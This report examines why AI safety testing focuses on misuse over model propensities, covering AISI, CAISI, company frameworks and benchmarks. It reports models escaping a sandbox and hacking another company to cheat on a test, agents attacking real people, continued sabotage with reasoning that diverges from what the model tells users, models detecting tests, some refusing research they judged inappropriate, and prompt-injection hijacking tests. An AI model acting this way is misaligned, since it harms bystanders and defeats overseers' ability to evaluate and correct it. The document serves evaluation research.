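# Why AI testing concentrates on misuse: measurability, mandate, legibility, legal defensibility and classified expertise compared

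## What misuse tests and behaviour tests are, and who runs them

Developers of the most capable AI models test them for danger, as do government institutes and outside specialists. Much of this effort goes into finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Less goes into finding out whether the model itself would act against the wishes of the people running it, although models did so more than once during tests in 2026.

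### Three kinds of test

A misuse test measures how much a model could help a person cause harm, for example with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a live virus. Those with a frontier model (one of the most advanced available) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet. Odds differ from probabilities, so if one in five of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that a little over half of the other group did.

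The gap between two such groups is the model's uplift: the increase in a person's success at a harmful task with a model's help, compared with existing tools such as web search. Uplift on paper need not carry over to the bench. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which CSIS also cites, access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. Uplift also depends on who gets the help. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the attackers that twelve developers have in mind in their safety policies. The descriptions run from a bare label such as "terrorists" to someone with the skills of a talented computer-science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power, and some policies describe no attacker at all. Official guidance on the method is only now taking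 shape. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from the US standards agency, reached its first public draft on 24 November 2026. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

Autonomy capability tests measure abilities that a model would need to escape human control, such as copying itself to another machine. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced one such test, SandboxEscapeBench, in March 2026. It tests whether AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) can break out of a sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment in which testers run them. The agents are told to escape, so a success is evidence that they can do it but not that they would try without being told.

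A test like that resembles a misuse test, and much of the skill involved is ordinary hacking, but it belongs with loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. Loss of control requires a model that is both able to get away and disposed to try. A tester who shows that a model cannot copy itself or leave its sandbox has therefore learned something about that risk without studying the model's behaviour. Once a model can do these things, its score is no longer reassuring, and the risk depends on what the model is inclined to do.

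Propensity tests, which some testers call behaviour tests or alignment evaluations, measure how readily a model does something harmful or unsanctioned when it has the chance, rather than whether it can. They look at whether the model deceives, sabotages or exceeds its instructions. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, put four models from Anthropic and OpenAI to work as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. Each model had to improve, change or monitor an AI model, sometimes itself, and had chances to do the job badly on purpose. The testers varied the aim of the research, the type of work, whether the model under study was the assistant itself, and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user. They found no sabotage, though two of the models often refused outright to help with research that the models described as inappropriate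 or concerning. This is only initial evidence, because a model might hold back until it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

Incompetence can look like sabotage, so a good propensity test has to separate the two. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives each model two simulated tools that would both finish the task, one safe and one harmful. The researchers told the model that both would work and explicitly warned it against the harmful one. They then made the safe tool return errors and applied pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. This design tests which tool the model chooses rather than how skilled it is. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% on the benchmark's measure of how often a model picks the harmful tool. The score rose to 59.3% when the researchers gave that tool an innocuous name but left its function and the warnings unchanged.

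Misuse tests and propensity tests can cover the same subjects. The scenarios in PropensityBench, for example, cover biology, chemistry and hacking as well as self-copying. A biology test is a misuse test if the testers want to know how far a model can help a person, and a propensity test if they want to know what the model chooses when left to decide for itself. US agencies make a similar distinction for accidents. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in the National Law Review, reports that NIST and two security agencies issued guidance in October 2026 defining a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. The agencies treat an action as instructed if an attacker hijacked the agent by planting commands in the material it reads.

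A single test can still yield evidence about both misuse and behaviour. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, for information that helped them cheat. The test measured hacking ability, as intended, but also produced unplanned evidence of misbehaviour. AISI disclosed in an *Incident Report* that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. By late September AISI was deliberately testing for such conduct. In its simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software or services that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

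### How testers go about it

Most tests of ability use one of four methods, all of which appear in AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024).

Question sets are the quickest kind of test. A model answers a list of questions, and software marks the answers, often using a second model to apply a rubric that experts wrote. One well-known set, which Zhang describes, has 322 questions that PhD-level virologists wrote about the practical know-how of a virology laboratory. Testers can repeat the same questions on every new model, but answering questions is not much like helping a person through a real project, and AISI advised against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

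Agent tasks, in which testers give the model tools and a job with many steps, are closer to real use than question sets. The usual agent task in cyber testing is "capture the flag", where the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Scoring is automatic because the model either finds the text or does not. Testers use both question sets and agent tasks to measure capability for autonomy as well as for misuse.

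In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model at length. They may follow the steps of a set scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. This method covers fewer things in more detail, and testers usually run each scenario only once.

Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who do not. Zhang cites a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, in which novices with access to several frontier models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with internet search alone. These studies are slow and need careful design, so AISI does not consider them practical for every subject. In 2024 it was piloting a tiered system to ration the effort. Automated tests came first and took a few days. Worrying results led to one or two weeks of closer work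 and then, if needed, several weeks of full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study.

Propensity tests mostly need a fifth method, the simulated scenario, because testers want to see what a model does in a situation it treats as real. Souly and colleagues used a second model to play the user and invent every tool's output. When the model under test refused, or wrote that the situation looked like a test, the second model could rewind the conversation and try another approach. The off-the-shelf version of their software often produced implausible tools and obviously fake responses, so they recreated the environment of a commercial coding assistant by inspecting the requests it sends. An automated grader then flagged transcripts for possible sabotage, but when people read a sample of those transcripts, they found that every one was a false alarm.

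### Who does the testing

Companies have access to their models before anyone else, and they test the models themselves. They publish the results in a system card, a document released with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of alignment, which measure how far the model behaves as its developer intends. Days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

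AISI began its evaluation work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It tests models before and after release, publishes much of its method and has open-sourced its testing software. In 2024 it listed the subjects of its tests as chemical, biological and cyber misuse; effects on society; the strength of companies' safeguards; and "autonomous systems", by which it meant agents acting in ways that might limit human oversight. It has since added propensity tests like those of Souly and colleagues.

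The American counterpart is part of NIST, within the Department of Commerce. It too began as an AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed CAISSI in 2026; this report calls it CAISI throughout. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weakened safeguards or none, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. The Department of Commerce has told it to develop and run evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, but it is small for that task. According to the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing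 its research.

Both institutes test models by voluntary agreement, and a company does not need their approval to release a product. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026, in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, that all the major frontier developers were taking part in US testing but that CAISI lacked permanent legal standing. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026. It had not made the framework public by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The institutes' influence therefore depends on companies' willingness to hand over models and act on the findings.

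The remaining group is independent evaluators, which include nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio, commercial firms, and university researchers. Most of the researchers behind PropensityBench were at Scale AI or one of three universities, but one worked at Google DeepMind, which develops frontier models, and another at Netflix. Independent evaluators have no government remit, so their choice of subjects is a useful comparison. But they depend on developers for access to unreleased models. The Associated Press notes that the big AI companies can limit evaluators' access and stop using their services.

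### Five explanations, and a separate question

This report compares five explanations for why the testing mix (the share of effort that goes to misuse, autonomy capability, propensity and other subjects) leans towards misuse. The measurability explanation is that testers can get a valid result on misuse more cheaply and reliably than on propensity. The mandate explanation is that governments have set their testing bodies tasks and limits that point towards national security. Under the classified expertise explanation, governments concentrate on weapons and adversaries because they hold secret knowledge about them that only people with security clearance may use. The legibility explanation is that an official without technical training can easily understand a weapon or a hacked network and see what to do about it, but finds a model's tendencies much harder to grasp. The legal defensibility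 explanation is that evidence about misuse would hold up better if somebody challenged a decision based on it in court or before a regulator.

These explanations are claims about causes, and more than one may be true. They may also apply to different testers. A government mandate can directly account for what AISI or CAISI does, but it can account for what a company does only indirectly, if at all.

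Why testing has its current mix of subjects and whether that mix is right are different questions, but people often treat them as one. AISI did so, reasonably enough, when it explained in 2024 that it had looked for the risks with the greatest potential for harm, areas where government has particular expertise, and work that others were not already doing. Those are reasons in favour of a mix, and they also partly explain it if AISI's staff acted on them. Finding out whether they did takes evidence about how the institute made its decisions, not an argument about which risk is worse.

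The question here is why AI testing concentrates on misuse, not whether it should. If testers favour misuse because it is easy to measure, the mix of tests could still be a good one, since an easy and valid measurement of a grave danger is worth having. Sehwag and colleagues hold that testing what a model can do without testing what it tends to do leaves a critical blind spot, and they could be right whichever of the five explanations is true.

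## How far AI testing leans towards misuse

There are three practical ways to gauge how far testing leans towards misuse. One is to check which topics an organisation lists in its official scope. Another is to count the tests it runs, or at least those it publishes. The third is to look only at tests that can change a release decision, such as those where a bad result obliges a company to add safeguards or hold a model back.

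These measures can disagree. An institute may list loss of control among its priorities for years before it publishes a test of what models tend to do, and a company may run many such tests without any rule for what happens if a model fails one. Official scope is easy to find, but a listed topic may have two people working on it or fifty. Published tests are better evidence of effort, although governments have good reasons to keep tests on weapons private. Tests that can change a decision matter most in practice, but outsiders know the least about them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the US administration declined to produce key documents on its voluntary framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit after a lawsuit. Without those documents, outsiders cannot tell which tests influence decisions to release a model.

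### The UK institute

Loss of control has been within AISI's scope from the beginning. In early 2024 AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, traced its agenda to a government paper that already named autonomous systems as a risk area. The UK government described the work on autonomous systems as testing whether models could replicate themselves, deceive humans and create more powerful models, which are questions about ability rather than propensity.

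By May 2025 the scope was wider. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* named six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Half of these are mainly about misuse. The autonomous systems team also aimed to explore models' propensity for severely misaligned actions, and AISI published its first test of this kind six months later.

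The table below counts posts on AISI's blog, a rough record of what it has published, from February 2024 to 26 October 2026. It includes posts whose title or summary reports results from testing AI systems or introduces a new test of them or of the measures around them. Each post is counted once, under its main question. The table excludes announcements, grants, software tools, statistical methods, guidance and summaries of earlier results. Some posts have no date, but their position in the list shows the year.

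| Main subject of the post | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 26 October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Chemical and biological capability | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraud and cybercrime | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Safeguards, and attacks on models | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Autonomy capability | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Oversight measures, such as monitors | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Propensity | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Influence on people and society | 0 | 2 | 3 |
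| Several subjects, or capability in general | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 22 |

Most of the 2024 posts counted here covered whole models. AISI's *Fourth progress report* describes an April exercise on publicly available models that covered cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. Later in the year, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. No post that year was mainly about propensity.

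The first one that did, AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, appeared on 26 November 2025 and examined whether three Anthropic models would sabotage safety research. Four more had appeared by the end of September 2026, covering the circumstances in which models act against users' intentions, sabotage in newer models, cheating during tests, and unsanctioned supply-chain attacks.

Cyber posts increased even faster. AISI published seven in 2026, including separate evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Of that year's 22 posts, 11 covered misuse or safeguards and four covered propensity. AISI therefore seems to have added propensity tests without cutting back on misuse testing.

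The change is easier to see within one team, AISI's Red Team. Its six posts between February and October 2025 were all about safeguards, attacks on models or the management of open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run). Of its seven posts between 26 November 2025 and 28 September 2026, five report propensity tests. The other two cover the monitors that AI companies use internally and a method of breaking safeguards.

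These counts are small, and a different counting rule would change them. Two of the 2026 posts under "influence on people and society" are about whether models admit to being AI and whether they tell users what they want to hear. The table follows AISI in treating these as work on human influence, but they could also count as propensity tests. The table also leaves out two posts about AISI's July 2026 incident, because the institute had not set out to test for the behaviour involved. Counting all four posts as propensity tests would raise the 2026 propensity figure to eight, close to the nine for cyber, chemical, biological and criminal misuse.

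The number of posts is also a poor measure of effort. The table has no cyber post for 2025, yet AISI had more than 80 automated cyber evaluations by May of that year. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, drew on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems and included cyber results at four levels of difficulty. It covered loss of control mainly through abilities such as self-replication. Success rates for self-replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the report noted that nobody had yet seen models try to replicate spontaneously.

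Because of secrecy, the published record probably understates how far AI testing leans towards misuse. The May 2025 agenda gives no details of AISI's work on dual-use science and says the institute's full methods and objectives are too sensitive to publish. Chemical and biological testing could therefore be a large part of AISI's work even though it accounts for only two posts in the table.

Tests that provide evidence on two subjects are also hard to count. The July incident came from one cyber challenge that AISI ran 122 times. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet.

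### The American institute

CAISI's official scope is narrower than AISI's. NIST's web page on the centre's functions states that its national-security evaluations will focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The page mentions covert, malicious behaviour by AI systems only in connection with systems from adversary countries.

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published five assessments of Chinese models. Much of their content tests neither misuse nor propensity. CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and found the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. It tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber tasks, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, of which one tested hacking and three tested mathematics. The main finding was that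 the model was about eight months behind the frontier, which is more about competition between countries than about danger.

The two July assessments had more on misuse. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) again covered general ability, but also tested whether attackers could hijack the model and whether its safeguards would stop it from helping with hacking or answering sensitive biological questions. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused on ten tasks that involved writing working exploits. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 only on cyber. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

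None of the three 2026 assessments contains a propensity test. The closest is the hijacking test on GLM-5.2, in which the testers planted commands in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether the model would carry them out. This measures how well the model resists an attacker, not what it does without one. CAISI has given the subject some attention on its research blog, where it has written about models cheating in agent evaluations.

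Biosecurity is prominent in CAISI's remit, but only one of its published 2026 assessments, on GLM-5.2, tested biological safeguards. The graders marked how willing and detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct. CAISI probably does more work on biology in private. In December 2025 it listed the evaluation of biomolecular prediction and design among its current projects.

Most of CAISI's testing is not public. When CAISI put its total at more than 40 evaluations in May 2026, only three of its assessments of Chinese models were public. With the two joint reports from 2024, that makes five, at most an eighth of the total. Those five are weak evidence about the mix of tests CAISI runs. They are unlikely to be representative, since an evaluation of an unreleased American model under a voluntary agreement is harder to publish than one of a Chinese model that anybody can download.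 The public record also depends on what the US government is prepared to release. White House officials asked CAISI in June to stop issuing public assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, though the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July.

### Companies

Companies' safety frameworks are the best public evidence on which tests can affect a release. These documents describe how a company will identify catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best score was 34% and the median was 18%.

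The reviewers found that frameworks tend to focus on categories chosen in advance, such as cyber-offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified. Frameworks do include loss of control, but the reviewers judged the measures against it "vastly underdeveloped". Companies typically offered open research directions instead of the mitigations the reviewers wanted.

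This difference affects what a company can do with a test result. The reviewers' model of a good framework pairs each risk threshold with a required level of protection. If tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, the company must reach that level or pause. For a biological risk, the protection might be a filter that blocks dangerous answers. Where the protection against loss of control is still a research question, a company that gets a worrying propensity result has no ready-made next step. Even on misuse, companies often hedge their commitments, using phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues also caution that they assessed written commitments, which may not match what companies do.

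Some companies do test propensity extensively. Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4, using capability evaluations, alignment audits and monitoring data. In its summer 2026 research on agentic misalignment, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on at least 14 models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. OpenAI also tests alignment before release, as its GPT-6 Astra system card shows.

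Propensity tests can influence a model's release only if they find problems beforehand. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment as severe as it later saw. So the weakness of propensity testing, at least at Anthropic, was not simply a lack of effort, and counting tests would not have revealed it.

### Public benchmarks

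The most detailed numbers on coverage come from *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), which studies public benchmarks, the standard question sets that companies use to advertise and compare models. It assesses how well these match the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control.

The researchers began with the technical reports and model cards of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and listed 23 benchmarks in common use. Only one, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has an obvious link to weapons, and only OpenAI and Anthropic used it. None tests for loss of control. The researchers then chose six benchmarks with a combined 194,955 questions. Five came from the list: MMLU, which is a large exam-style test, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and tests of common sense, truthfulness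 and social bias. The sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, was a newer set of expert questions.

Labelling that many questions by hand was impractical, so they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each one with any of 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the Code. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions for comparison. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

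The model labelled 31 questions as testing offensive cyber capability and 17 as testing CBRN, but none as testing evasion of human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. When the researchers grouped the labels under the Code's four risks, harmful manipulation accounted for 88.2% of the questions, CBRN for 1.7%, cyber offence for 0.8% and loss of control for 0.4%.

The public benchmarks in the study barely covered either misuse or loss of control, and they were not tilted towards misuse. The last three figures suggest somewhat more attention to misuse, but the groups behind them are very loose. Of the 1,595 questions under cyber offence, 1,353 have the label "lawlessness". The CBRN group has those same 1,353 questions and another 1,857 about a general tendency to use capabilities harmfully. Of the 844 questions under loss of control, 813 have the label "misalignment", and Prandi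 and colleagues found that these mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. Without those 813, loss of control has 31 questions, the same number as offensive cyber capability.

The benchmarks did cover hallucination (stating false things as fact), unreliability and bias. The Code classes all three as propensities, so by its definitions the benchmarks tested propensities far more than capabilities. Hardly any of those questions concern deception, sabotage or unsanctioned action.

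The study has several weaknesses as a measure of the whole field. Its six benchmarks leave out SecureBio's, the one on the longer list most likely to have raised the CBRN figure. The check against human experts is weak evidence about the rarest categories, because a sample of 597 would usually contain none of the 31 hacking questions. A capability could also score zero in the study even though a test for it existed. AISI had released RepliBench, a test of the skills needed for self-replication, in April 2025, four months before the study came out. Prandi and colleagues knew that companies also commission private evaluations from groups such as METR and Apollo, but their point was that none of this is part of the standard evidence companies show the public.

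That evidence has since improved, at least on loss of control. Besides PropensityBench and SandboxEscapeBench, researchers have built tests with the EU Code in mind. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a multi-turn benchmark for agents, reports an attack success rate of 94.0% on its loss-of-control scenarios. An attack success rate measures how often someone can lead a model into an unsafe result, not how often the model would get there by itself.

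In September 2026, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* introduced an index that rates models on each of the Code's four risks. The index runs items from existing safety benchmarks in their original form, then reworded with the same intent, and then in more realistic agent scenarios. Existing benchmarks could supply the items for its loss-of-control category, though the six in the 2025 study could not have done so. It is unclear whether companies will report such results in their model cards alongside the older benchmarks.

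### What needs explaining

Specialist safety testing by governments and frontier developers therefore leans towards misuse, but AI benchmarking in general does not. AISI began publishing work on propensity late and then expanded it quickly, while its cyber work grew even more. CAISI's 2026 assessments contain no propensity work. At companies, the lean is clearest in the frameworks, where commitments on weapons and hacking are better developed than those on loss of control, although Anthropic and OpenAI also run propensity tests.

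Comparing AISI with CAISI is especially useful for choosing between explanations. The two institutes share methods, sometimes test the same model together, and face the same scientific difficulty in finding out what a model is inclined to do. That difficulty could explain why AISI published nothing on propensity until November 2025, but it does not by itself explain why AISI then went ahead while CAISI, at least in public, did not. CAISI's budget, which is a fraction of AISI's, may be part of the reason.

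## Measurability: the claim that testers measure what they can

AISI described the scientific difficulty that it shares with CAISI when it published its first propensity test in November 2025. Finding out whether a model will misbehave, AISI wrote, is "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what it can do. The measurability explanation builds on that difficulty. It has two premises and a conclusion:

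1. Testers can get valid results about misuse capabilities at lower cost than valid results about propensities.
2. Testers favour questions that yield results.
3. Testing therefore leans towards misuse.

On this account, testing could focus more on misuse even if nobody thought misuse was the greater danger. The second premise is easy to accept, because an institute has a budget to justify, a company has a release date to meet, and an inconclusive study helps neither. The first premise is more open to dispute.

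### Why tendencies are harder to measure than abilities

One success without cheating proves that a model has an ability, such as breaking into a particular practice network, however many attempts it took. The tester can therefore tell the model to try, give it better tools and let it run for longer. A tester looking for a tendency can't elicit the behaviour this way, because a model that sabotages its work on request has shown only that it follows instructions. The behaviour has to arise unprompted, and if it never does, the tester must work out how much reassurance to take from its absence.

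A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives a rough upper bound on how often a model misbehaves when testers have seen no misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability of seeing no misbehaviour in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 297 clean trials, the upper bound is about 1%. To bound the rate at one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 clean trials.

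A bound of 1% is weak for a widely used product. A model that misbehaved at that rate would do so 10,000 times in a million tasks, compared with ten times at a rate of one in 100,000. The calculation also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, running 300,000 trials instead of 300 would not reveal the problem.

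It is also hard to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. One confirmed act of sabotage would prove that a model sometimes sabotages its work, just as one break-in proves that it can hack. In practice, though, tests for dangerous abilities now often find them, and a company can respond by adding safeguards. Tests for sabotage have mostly found nothing, and that result is the hardest to interpret.

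Testers also need to know what they are looking for. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) lists five steps where the company restricts its models' help, from planning and evading supply controls to laboratory methods. xAI developed the list with SecureBio, NIST, RAND and others. xAI had no such list for loss of control, and called the exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) keeps that wording.

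In 2025 xAI's condition for releasing a model, meant to address the risk of people losing control of it, was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK. This benchmark compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. MASK is quick to run, but a pass is very weak evidence about whether people could lose control of the model, and xAI had no argument linking the two. It also reported that realistic tests are hard to build, because a model may change its behaviour if it recognises that it is being tested.

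Another obstacle is theoretical. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that propensity measurement has lagged mainly because it lacked a formal model. For abilities, testers can borrow one from educational testing:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. In this formula more ability always raises the chance of success, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. Suppose a model must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble pays best on average, so the model can fail by being too cautious and taking the $10, or too reckless and taking the 1% chance. The researchers therefore multiplied two curves of this kind, one that rises at the lower limit of an acceptable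 band and one that falls at the upper limit. The tendencies they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks.

Without such a model, a propensity score depends heavily on which situations the tester happened to choose. It can also conflate what a model tends to do with what it is able to do. But the four traits in the study were mild: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a readiness to pronounce on unfamiliar subjects. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) has since supplied further scoring rubrics and test items, which should make such tests easier to build. Better scales do not help with very rare behaviour, or with a model that can recognise a test.

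### AISI's search for sabotage

Much of the work on AISI's first propensity test went into realism. Souly and colleagues separated two reasons why a model might suspect it is being tested. The environment may be unconvincing, with odd tools or an odd user, or the task may be suspicious, such as a request to reduce another model's drive for self-preservation. To check the environment, they took records of real work AISI staff had done with the coding assistant Claude Code and ran the same tasks in their simulation. They then asked models which of two transcripts came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

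The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as tests. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers could not read its reasoning. They suspect that some of this awareness is unavoidable, since few people yet give models such sensitive work.

Finding no sabotage also made the test harder to check. Without confirmed examples of sabotage, the team could not properly tune its automated grader, so it relied on people reading transcripts. Cyber testers rarely have this problem, because they know in advance what counts as success.

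UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, describes a larger version with 297 scenarios that varied in similar ways. The testers ran four Anthropic models through them: Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, both before release, and the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Each model had to complete a whole task without human intervention. None spontaneously sabotaged the research, and the two newer models almost never refused to help.

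If each scenario is an independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on a model's true rate of sabotage in such scenarios. That bound is too low, because scenarios built by recombining a few ingredients resemble one another, so 297 of them provide less information than 297 unrelated trials would.

AISI added a second test so that it did not have to wait for a model to misbehave. A separate model wrote the beginning of a sabotage attempt, the testers cut it off at various points, and the model under test had to continue as if the earlier work were its own. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued an attempt that already included reasoning about sabotage, its private reasoning did not match what it told users. The figure was 5–8% for Opus 4.6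 and Sonnet 4.6.

These continuation tests are one way to address the rare-event problem, since they show differences between models without hundreds of thousands of runs. But they are less relevant to real use, where a model would seldom take over a half-finished act of sabotage, and UK AISI does not know whether models that continue sabotage are more likely to start it. UK AISI also advised caution about the results because all four models, when asked, could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use.

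AISI's next large study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found a lot of bad behaviour. The researchers reconstructed a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked real people during a cyber test. They restarted the model in a simulation just before the attack and edited its summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, although it usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

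Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended on the wording of the question. The researchers also built 100 simulated cyber challenges, ran eight models through them and found unsanctioned attacks by models other than Mythos 5.

A propensity test can therefore give a clear positive result from a few runs when the behaviour is common. The study's good results are harder to trust. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models that did not attack, and the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the reconstruction because it recognised simulations too often. If newer models keep getting better at recognising tests, the first premise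 of the measurability argument will become more true.

### Misuse tests are not always cheap or valid

The first premise also depends on misuse tests being cheap and valid, but the most realistic ones are slow and expensive. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that large uplift studies with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse. They found few such studies, and criticised those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, commissioned by AISI, that ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

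In biology, the results vary with the stage of the work. In AISI's own protocol-writing study, models raised novices' odds of success by a factor of 4.7, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9, so even the low end is a large effect. Protocols had to score at least five out of ten to count as feasible, and AISI checked a selection of them in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

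The results at the laboratory bench were much less clear. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), four of 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of 76 with only the internet. The interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut people's chances by three quarters or more than doubled them. This trial illustrates why Vaccaro and colleagues warn against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. It did find some benefit in one task, growing cells. Among participants who stayed for the full study, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without.

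Few people had predicted this outcome. According to *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, the trial took eight weeks, and the median forecaster had expected 27% of people with models to finish and 12% of those without. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the trial, describes a considerable gap between what digital benchmarks had suggested models could do and what they could achieve in a laboratory.

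Biology was nonetheless an early priority. AISI had chemical and biological misuse on its list of subjects in 2024, before results from any of these trials had been published. If testers had chosen subjects by how easily they could get a valid result about real harm, they would probably have come to biology much later.

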